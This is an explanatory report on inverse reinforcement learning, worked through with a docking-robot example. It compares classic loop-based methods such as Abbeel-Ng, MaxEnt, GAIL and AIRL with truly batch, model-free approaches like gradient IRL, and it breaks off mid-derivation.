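# Model-free inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward from expert demonstrations without sampling the environment

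## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it start from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's observed behaviour. In ordinary, or forward, reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function that scores each step with a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In IRL, the task is to find a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it.

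Economists observe workers choosing between job offers, health researchers study physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers log expert drivers and helicopter pilots (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*). In each case the data are a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. Most IRL methods also need either a model of how the environment responds to actions or the chance to try actions in it. Model-free batch methods, the subject of this report, need neither.

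### The decision process

IRL researchers usually model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and a start distribution $\mu$ gives the chance of beginning in each state.

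A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad s_0 \sim \mu.$$

An optimal policy is one that maximises $J$. Three further quantities describe how good a policy is from a particular point onwards. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when $\pi$ also picks the first action. The advantage is the difference:

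$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

For a small example, take a robot that is either on its charging dock or away from it. It has two commands. *Stay* keeps it where it is and *switch* takes it to the other place, both without fail. The reward is 1 for every step that begins on the dock and 0 for every other step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is plainly to switch when away and stay when docked. A robot that sits on the dock for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that starts away spends a step getting there and collects 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under this best policy the numbers are:

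| State | Action | Reward | Q-function | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Switch | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Away | Stay | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| Docked | Stay | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Docked | Switch | 1 | 9.1 | 10 | −0.9 |

No action has a positive advantage, so no change to the policy would improve it. That is the test of optimality.

Now delete the reward column, and with it everything to its right. An observer sees the robot switch when away and stay when docked, and has to work out what reward would make sense of this. In general the learner has a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ produced by an expert policy $\pi_E$, and looks for a reward $r$ such that

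$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; r).$$

The learner usually does not know the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and has to estimate it from the demonstrations. It also assumes that the expert is good at the task, which cannot be confirmed from the demonstrations alone. If the expert is clumsy, the learner will infer a reward under which the expert's mistakes look intentional.

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful because rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to another car's and −1 for each action that widens the difference. This captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the safe distance to the cars in front and behind. The designer then has to add terms and tune them by trial and error. Recordings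 of real drivers on entry ramps already exist, and they reflect all of these considerations.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

As stated, the problem has too many solutions. If the robot receives a constant reward $c$ at every step, whatever it does, every policy has return $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A reward of zero everywhere is the case $c = 0$. (This assumes the process never ends. If episodes can end, a positive constant favours policies that prolong them.) Multiplying a reward by any positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same number. The robot therefore behaves the same way whether the dock is worth 50 a step or 1. Russell noticed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed in this way, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement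 learning* that it remains so even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

A learner can exclude constant rewards by decree and can fix the scale by convention. Potential-based shaping is more troublesome. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied it as a way to speed up forward learning with extra rewards that do not distort the task. Take any function of state $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and change the reward to

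$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The optimal policies do not change, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

$$\text{so}\quad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

In the first line, every potential after $\Phi(s_0)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, provided $\Phi$ is bounded. In the second, the shift is the same for every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The value $V^\pi(s)$ shifts by the same amount, so the advantage stays the same, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in a short lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the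 reward apart from shaping and positive rescaling can change the optimal policy in some MDP.

In the robot example, shaping can turn a reward for being docked into a penalty for every action the expert does not take. If we use the value function as the potential, $\Phi$ is 9 when the robot is away and 10 when it is docked. The shaped reward for switching when away is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The same arithmetic gives 0 for staying when docked and −0.9 for each of the other two choices.

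Such a reward is always available. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, note that assigning 0 to the expert's observed actions and −1 to all others makes the expert optimal. This reward fits perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates the expert's policy. In the robot's case, no amount of observation could rule it out, because it is a shaped and rescaled copy of the true reward. An IRL method therefore needs some other basis for choosing between rewards, and methods differ largely in the basis they use.

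### Copying the expert, and reasons to want the reward as well

Someone who only wants a machine to act like the expert has a shorter route. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

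Behavioural cloning needs no reward, model or access to the environment, but its errors compound. A small mistake can take the cloned policy to a state the expert never visited, where the data offer no guidance and it makes a larger mistake. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wrote that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance with a humanoid body. On a simple reaching task, though, it needed fewer demonstrations than their own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). How badly errors compound depends heavily on the task and on how much of the state space the demonstrations cover. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) also criticises cloning for compounding error and poor generalisation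 beyond the demonstrated states.

Ho and Ermon also question why, if the goal is to imitate, a learner should use computation to recover a reward that does not itself specify how to act. This is a good question for pure imitation in unchanged conditions.

One reason to recover a reward is that the reward itself is often what the researcher wants to know. Kang's health economist wants to learn how physicians trade risk against benefit, which the reward would show, and doesn't plan to build an artificial physician. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) likewise cite preference elicitation, or finding out what people want, as a case where the goal is to learn the reward itself.

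A recovered reward can also transfer to changed conditions. Even a slight change in how actions work can make a policy useless. Because a reward describes the aim, a learner can optimise it again in the new environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A policy copied from the expert using GAIL scored −58.8 on the damaged body. A new policy, trained on a reward recovered from the healthy ant using their method, AIRL, scored 130.3, and the ant crawled forward on its hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the recovered reward captured much of the aim but not all of it.

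That result depended on which reward the method recovered. If a technician crosses the robot's wires, *stay* moves it and *switch* leaves it where it is. Retrained on the original reward, the robot learns the new commands and drives to the dock. Retrained on the reward that penalizes every departure from the expert, a robot that starts away from the dock issues *switch* forever, incurs no penalty and never gets there. Fu and colleagues argue more generally that a shaped reward written as a function of state and action alone has the old transitions built into it, so the potentials no longer cancel once the transitions change. The 130.3 came from a reward that AIRL had restricted to depend only on the state. In a maze where the experimenters had moved a wall, rewards that also depended on the action sent the agent down its old path, which was now blocked. Transfer is therefore a reason to want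 the right reward, because one that only fits the demonstrations may fail when the environment changes.

### Three kinds of access to the environment

IRL methods also differ in what they assume about the environment. In the classical setting, the learner knows the transition probabilities $P$. Arora and Doshi's diagram of the classical pipeline includes them among the inputs, and Ramachandran and Amir define IRL as learning a reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert". A learner that knows $P$ can compute the return of any policy under any candidate reward without acting in the environment. Knowing $P$ is a reasonable assumption for a board game, but nobody knows it for a hospital ward.

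In a second setting, the learner does not know $P$ but can act in the environment, or in a simulator of it, and see what happens. GAIL and AIRL work in this setting. Both train a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and both run the current policy in the environment to collect new trajectories in every round of training. Ho and Ermon correctly call GAIL model-free, since it never builds a model of the transitions. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) gives the interaction as part of the reason for the label, calling such a method model-free "since the policy freely acts in the environment". GAIL needs many environment samples, and Ho and Ermon report that it took about as many as training the expert by reinforcement learning had. A researcher who has only patient records cannot use a method of this kind,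 even though it is called model-free.

The third setting is the fixed batch. The learner has only the log and cannot query the expert again or test an action. Lazzati and colleagues argue that most applications of IRL look like this, although much of the theory assumes a learner who can explore at will. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) prefers the term "offline", because some writers use "batch" for algorithms that process data in batches and keep collecting more between them. Here, both words mean that data collection is over.

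Batch and model-free are separate conditions. GAIL, for example, is model-free but interacts with the environment. A method that fits a transition model to the log and then tries out policies inside that model is batch but not model-free, and any error in the fitted model passes into the reward. Researchers who work on rewards for real-world records therefore reserve the term "truly batch model-free" for methods that use no interaction and no transition model, whether supplied or learned. In 2021 they counted only two families of such methods, one built on classification and the other on policy gradients, the derivatives of a policy's expected return with respect to its parameters. Newer work has added others. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), for instance, presents a method that trains on a fixed dataset without environment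 interaction or simulated runs through a learned model.

The restriction on sampling the environment applies only to recovering the reward. Using the reward is a separate step, and training a new policy on it may well require an environment. In the experiments with the loop-free method, a policy was trained on the recovered reward and then run in the original environment to see how well it did.

A fixed batch of demonstrations doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. The docking robot's log shows it moving from away to docked and staying on the dock, but never staying away or leaving the dock. Without a model, an observer cannot tell where those missing actions would have led, and so cannot check that their Q-values are lower than those of the expert's choices. More recordings of the same kind do not help, since Lazzati and colleagues show that the transitions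 for actions outside the log remain unknown even with unlimited data. Some methods require a second log, recorded while a less expert policy tried other actions. If the expert acts with some randomness and occasionally takes a worse action, the demonstrations themselves contain a little of this evidence.

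## Why do classic methods sample the environment for every candidate reward and need hand-built features?

Most classic IRL methods run the same loop. The learner proposes a reward, finds a policy that does well under it, compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and revises the reward to narrow the difference. Arora and Doshi present many of the field's methods as versions of this loop. They note that most of the time in each pass goes to the forward problem of finding a good policy for a given reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

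### From a formula to a loop

The earliest method has no loop, but the learner has to know everything about the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with a finite set of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an expert whose whole policy the learner knows. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for the expert to be optimal in a few lines. Write $a_1$ for the expert's action in each state and $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert is optimal if no other action has a higher Q-value in any state. The reward for being in a state is the same whichever action follows, so it drops out of the comparison. Only the value of where each action leads remains:

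$$P_{a_1} V^{\pi_E} \succeq P_a V^{\pi_E} \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. The value is itself a function of the reward, $V^{\pi_E} = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $R$ lists the reward of each state. Substituting this gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

For the docking robot, both of the expert's choices end on the dock and both alternatives end away from it, so the condition reduces to $R(\text{docked}) \ge R(\text{away})$. Constant rewards satisfy it too, so Ng and Russell need a way to choose among the rewards that fit. They use a linear program, explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that widens the gap between the expert's action and the next best one while penalising large rewards. The program also bounds the rewards, because otherwise the gap could grow without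 limit. With bounds of −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the robot gets +1 for being docked and −1 for being away. This is the original reward doubled and lowered by 1, so it ranks policies in the same order.

The formula is difficult to apply because it requires $P_a$ for every action, including those the expert rejected. The demonstrations only show where the expert's own actions lead.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm takes recorded trajectories instead of a full policy, and it introduces the loop. The learner writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and starts with one random policy. It estimates the value of the expert's policy and its own by averaging over many trials. A linear program then picks the weights that put the expert furthest ahead. The learner runs reinforcement learning on the new reward, adds the resulting policy to its collection, and repeats. An optimal policy must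 do at least as well as every other policy, but there are too many to list, so each round of reinforcement learning finds the best one under the current reward to compare with the expert's. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged the algorithm not very practical or efficient, though an important first step.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the loop into a method with guarantees. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The return of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature it collects:

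$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad J(\pi; r) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations. The learner gets the expert's by averaging over the demonstrations, without a model. If another policy's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights.

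In the robot example, the two features mark whether the robot is away or docked, and it starts away. The expert spends one step away and then stays on the dock, so its feature expectations are (1, 9). Suppose the learner's first policy always stays put, which gives (10, 0). The weight vector of length 1 that most favours the expert over this policy points along the difference, (−9, 9), so it is about (−0.71, 0.71). Solving the forward problem for that reward gives a policy that drives to the dock and stays there. Its feature expectations are also (1, 9), so the loop stops.

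In a larger problem, the new policy usually differs from the expert in some other direction, so the next weight vector has to separate the expert from every policy found so far. Abbeel and Ng point out that finding this vector is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing the method with a later proposal, describes the whole loop as two components. One produces a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the learner's policies so far, and the other searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

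With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends within

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

passes. The number of states does not appear in this bound. It is pessimistic, though. For 15 features, a discount of 0.9 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the expression comes to about 34,000 before any constant factor.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a simulated car, which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, giving 1,200 recorded samples per style. They used 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The program ran 30 passes and solved a discretised version of the driving problem from scratch on each one. The researchers then looked through the resulting policies and picked one by hand.

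The learned policies reproduced all five styles, at least when judged by eye. The weight on colliding was −0.077 for a driver who tried to avoid collisions and +0.234 for one who tried to hit other cars. These signs make sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee them. Abbeel and Ng stress that their method may never recover the expert's reward, because it guarantees only the policy's performance.

### Why the gradient needs the learner's own behaviour

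Several different weight vectors, and several mixtures of policies, can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Among all distributions that match the expert's feature expectations, they take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form. If $f(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of features along a trajectory $\tau$,

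$$p_w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau')).$$

Trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely, but the expert can still choose a worse one occasionally. Researchers call an expert of this kind soft-optimal. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w \cdot \hat\mu_E - \log Z(w)$, where $\hat\mu_E$ is the average of $f$ over the recordings. Differentiating it gives

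$$\nabla_w L = \hat\mu_E - \sum_\tau p_w(\tau) f(\tau) = \hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w).$$

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus those of the policy that the current reward produces. When both weights are zero, the robot issues commands at random, and its feature expectations are (5.5, 4.5). The gradient is then (−4.5, 4.5), so a step along it lowers the reward for being away and raises the reward for being docked.

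The learner computes the expert's feature expectations once, from the log. But the policy $\pi_w$ changes whenever the weights do, and it may visit states that the expert never visited, so the log doesn't directly provide its feature expectations. For each new policy, the learner must either compute them from the transition probabilities or estimate them by running the policy in the environment.

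The classic solution is to compute them from the known model, working backwards to find the soft-optimal policy and then forwards to find how often that policy visits each state. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi routes, where a road map supplies most of the model.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL has the same requirement. It assigns a probability to each candidate reward, and the probability of the expert's actions under a candidate depends on that candidate's optimal Q-function.

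### What the loop costs

For illustration, suppose a learner tries 30 candidate rewards and needs 200,000 environment steps to train a policy for each, or 6 million steps in total. If the expert supplied 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the learner takes 3,000 environment steps for every one of the 2,000 recorded steps. At ten steps a second, the rate of Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the demonstrations last a little over three minutes and the training lasts almost seven days. This may not matter much in a simulator that runs faster than real time, but it rules the method out on a real road or with real patients.

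A learner with a known model of the environment does not need to sample it, but must still solve the forward problem for every candidate reward. Adams and colleagues note that dynamic programming can do this when the learner knows every part of the decision process and the number of states is fairly small. Arora and Doshi add that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. Six quantities with ten levels each give a million states. Continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, need fine divisions, which increase the number further. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) describes solving the forward problem inside the loop as especially hard for real robots with unknown dynamics.

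One remedy is to try fewer rewards. Arora and Doshi report that a game-theoretic variant of Abbeel and Ng's method needs a number of passes that grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k \ln k$. Bayesian methods can skip any candidate whose decision process closely resembles one already solved. Both approaches still solve the forward problem repeatedly.

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, called this repeated solving a significant barrier to using IRL. They suggested searching for the reward and the policy side by side. A small change to the reward usually changes the solution only slightly, so solving the forward problem from scratch each time seems wasteful.

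### Interleaving the two updates

Many later methods do something close to this. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* writes the problem that they share as

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; J(\pi; r) + \epsilon\, H(\pi) - J(\pi_E; r),$$

where $H$ is an entropy bonus and $\epsilon$ sets its size. The inner maximisation is the forward problem. The outer minimisation raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. A nested loop solves the inner problem fully before each change to the reward. Single-loop methods, such as a recent form of maximum-likelihood IRL, take only one or a few steps of policy improvement between changes.

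GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, also alternates between updating its classifier and improving the policy, with the classifier's output as the reward. The policy gets more reward when the classifier mistakes its actions for the expert's. The method is similar to Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it uses a neural network instead of a support vector machine and improves the policy a little each round instead of solving for it fully.

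If GAIL succeeds, the learner behaves exactly like the expert and the classifier can only guess. Its output is then the same everywhere, so it is useless as a reward. AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, avoids this by giving the classifier a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. The classifier is given the learner's policy $\pi$, so training only has to fit $f$. Fu and colleagues take the reward from $f$, which still carries information when the classifier can do no better than guess.

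Interleaving can greatly reduce the number of environment samples. GAIL needs about as many as training the expert took, so in the invented example it would use 200,000 steps instead of 6 million. Those 200,000 steps are still a hundred times the length of the log. The alternating updates can also be unstable. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) notes that adversarial training often needs several tricks to stay stable. The loop-free method drops the alternation, and its inventors report that it trains two to three times faster than the quickest alternatives in most of their tests.

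Like GAIL and AIRL, single-loop maximum likelihood runs the learner's policy to compare its behavior with the expert's, so it cannot work on a fixed batch of data either.

### Sampling once and reweighting

Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces repeated sampling with a single round of it. As Arora and Doshi describe the method, the learner collects trajectories from some baseline policy and then uses importance sampling, a way of estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. For each new set of weights $w$, it estimates the learner's feature expectations as a weighted average over the same trajectories:

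$$\mu(\pi_w) \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, f(\tau_i), \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau_i))}{\pi_b(\tau_i)}.$$

Here $\pi_b(\tau_i)$ is the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities along the trajectory. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same under both distributions and cancel, so the method doesn't need them.

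Suppose the robot makes three runs of four steps under random commands, starting off the dock each time, and spends 0, 1 and 3 steps on the dock. The expert would spend 3. With no discounting and a reward of 1 for each docked step, the three runs get weights proportional to 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and the estimate is 2.65 docked steps. The expert's count is higher, so the reward for docking goes up. At a reward of 2, the same three runs give an estimate of 2.96, without the robot having to move again.

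By then, a single run has 98% of the weight. This is the method's weakness, because estimates based on one or two trajectories are unreliable. If the random commands had never produced the run with three docked steps, no reward could have raised the estimate above 1. In a long task with many possible actions, an exploratory policy may never do anything like what the expert does.

Guided cost learning addresses this by training its sampling policy on the current reward, so that new trajectories come from regions where that reward is high. Arora and Doshi describe this as interleaving reinforcement learning with IRL, so the method must again sample the environment repeatedly. Relative entropy IRL can use a fixed log of exploratory behaviour if one already exists. The expert's demonstrations alone are not enough, because they contain few of the alternatives needed for the weighted average.

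### What the feature list decides

Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, Abbeel and Ng's method, and maximum-entropy IRL in its original form all take the reward to be a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a).$$

This keeps the number of unknowns small. It also lets the learner measure each policy's feature expectations once and then compute that policy's return under any weights by multiplication. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, one for each block of squares. It came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. It needed even fewer when it was told which features had non-zero weights. Their program knew the grid's transition probabilities and solved each forward problem exactly, so the experiment tested how many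 demonstrations the method needs but not how much sampling.

The saving depends on the list of features, which a person writes before any learning starts.

If the feature list leaves something out, it may be unable to express the reward behind the expert's behaviour. For example, if the robot's only feature is 1 when the command is *switch* and 0 otherwise, a positive weight makes it switch for ever and a negative weight means it never switches. The expert switches once and then stays, which only a weight of zero allows. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features miss the true reward by at most some amount in any state, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to that amount. However, the constant of proportionality can be large. With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.1 a step can shift a policy's return by 1, and the robot's best possible return is 10.

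A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose drivers on an entry ramp slow down when the gap ahead is short, but the feature list includes only speed and not the gap. The method may then assign a higher reward to slow driving in general.

Two copies of a feature can express nothing that one copy cannot. Only the sum of their weights affects behaviour, so a researcher learns little from either weight alone. Duplicates can also affect the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng's method limits the length of the weight vector, and under that limit, splitting weight equally between two copies allows $\sqrt{2}$ times as much total weight as putting it all on one. The duplicated feature therefore acts like a single feature recorded on a larger scale.

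Neu and Szepesvári show how much scale can matter. In their example there are two features with equal true weights. The learner's policy matches the expert on the second feature and falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on the first, where the expert's own total is zero. If the true reward in fact measures the features in units that multiply them by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, then

$$\frac{\text{learner's return}}{\text{expert's return}} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{E,2}},$$

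where $\mu_{E,2}$ is the expert's total on the second feature. Take $\varepsilon$ as 0.1 and $\mu_{E,2}$ as 1. If the learner has the scales right, it gets 90% of the expert's return. If the first feature should count ten times as much relative to the second, it gets nothing, and at a hundred times it loses nine times what the expert gains. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only for a true weight vector of limited length, and a change of units can break that condition without anyone noticing.

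Neu and Szepesvári proposed comparing policies instead of feature totals. Their method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy assigns the same action probabilities as the expert. One version uses natural gradients, which choose each step by its effect on the policy, so the way the reward is expressed matters much less. They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. In one variation, they mixed the features together with a random matrix, and the true reward could still be expressed with the mixed features. In another, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's largest value, and the true reward generally could no longer be expressed exactly. The figures below are mean errors in the learned policy's action probabilities.

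| Method | Original features | Mixed features | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.0163 |
| Gradient with adaptive step sizes | 0.0130 | 0.0110 | 0.0197 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 | 0.0256 | 0.1377 |
| Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method | 0.0473 | 0.0702 | 0.2473 |

The noisy features harmed the plain gradient and the max-margin method far more than the other two methods. The effect of mixing on the max-margin method is less certain, since its errors on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.15, three times their mean. The error measure also favours Neu and Szepesvári's methods, which minimise a version of it directly, over Abbeel and Ng's, which does not. Neu and Szepesvári partly offset this by scoring the max-margin method on the best policy it found in its first 100 passes. All four methods solved the grid's decision process again at each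 step, using its known transition probabilities.

### Building the features by program

Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by calling for methods that construct features automatically. Levine and colleagues introduced one, called FIRL, in 2010. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the designer supplies simple yes-or-no properties of a state, such as "in the right lane" or "a car is close ahead". The program starts with no reward features. It alternates between finding a reward consistent with the demonstrations and fitting a small regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it becomes a new feature that the next reward can use, such as being in the right lane with a car close ahead.

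FIRL needs fewer passes than Abbeel and Ng's projection method, a simpler variant of their max-margin method, but each pass takes longer. Its rewards can also carry over to a slightly different environment that has the same basic properties. But FIRL still uses a model of the environment to check each reward against the demonstrations. A person also still has to supply the properties it combines, and its trees can't account for the car behind if none of those properties describes it.

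Neural networks go further. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in maximum-entropy IRL with a network, and guided cost learning does the same in its sampled version. For a reward $r_\theta$ with network parameters $\theta$, the gradient keeps the same shape:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

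The learner no longer needs a list of features, but it still needs information about what its own policy $\pi_\theta$ would do. Instead of choosing features, the designer chooses which measurements enter the network, how large it is, and whether the reward may depend on the action. In Fu and colleagues' tests with the damaged ant and the moved wall, excluding the action affected whether the reward transferred. Jain and colleagues list the need to fix a class of rewards in advance as one of the remaining problems of adversarial IRL.

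Their own method learns the features while it trains the policy. It estimates the expert's and the learner's feature totals and uses the difference as the reward weights, much as Abbeel and Ng's first pass does. It then improves the policy directly, without a separate search for a reward. From a single demonstration with no record of the expert's actions, it beat its competitors by 16% on average across ten simulated control tasks. The features must be rich enough to express the expert's reward, and Jain and colleagues concede that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information. The method also learns the features from transitions it gathers by running its policy in the environment. A learner that had only the expert's demonstrations would have to learn its features and test candidate rewards using only those demonstrations.

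## How can demonstrations alone show whether a reward fits the expert?

In the classic approach, a learner repeatedly finds the best policy under a candidate reward and compares it with the expert's. It takes less computation to check whether a small change to the expert's policy would raise its return under that reward. If so, the expert is not optimal for the reward. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, turned this test into a method called gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL), which needs only the demonstrations and never has to find the best policy for a candidate reward.

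The test requires a policy that can change smoothly. Suppose the expert's policy belongs to a family $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of numbers and the action probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$. For a driver, $\theta$ might be a single number that sets how hard to steer back for each metre off centre. A smooth function is flat at any maximum inside its range. So if the expert's parameters $\theta_E$ maximise the return under a reward $r$, then

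$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta; r)\big|_{\theta=\theta_E} = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the expert's policy gradient under $r$, and a reward that makes it zero is called compatible. Neu and Szepesvári instead followed gradients with respect to the reward's parameters.

### Why the log is enough

A change in $\theta$ affects which states the expert reaches as well as what it does there, so the policy gradient might seem to require a model of the environment. It does not. Write the return as a sum over trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

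$$J(\pi_\theta; r) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the discounted reward along $\tau$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The start distribution and the transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's own terms remain:

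$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

At $\theta = \theta_E$, this is an average over the expert's own trajectories, and the demonstrations are a sample of them. In maximum-entropy IRL, the average was over the trajectories of a policy that changed with every candidate reward. Here the candidate reward affects only $R(\tau)$, so the learner can test another reward by rescoring the same demonstrations.

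Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a form that uses the Q-function instead of the whole trajectory's reward:

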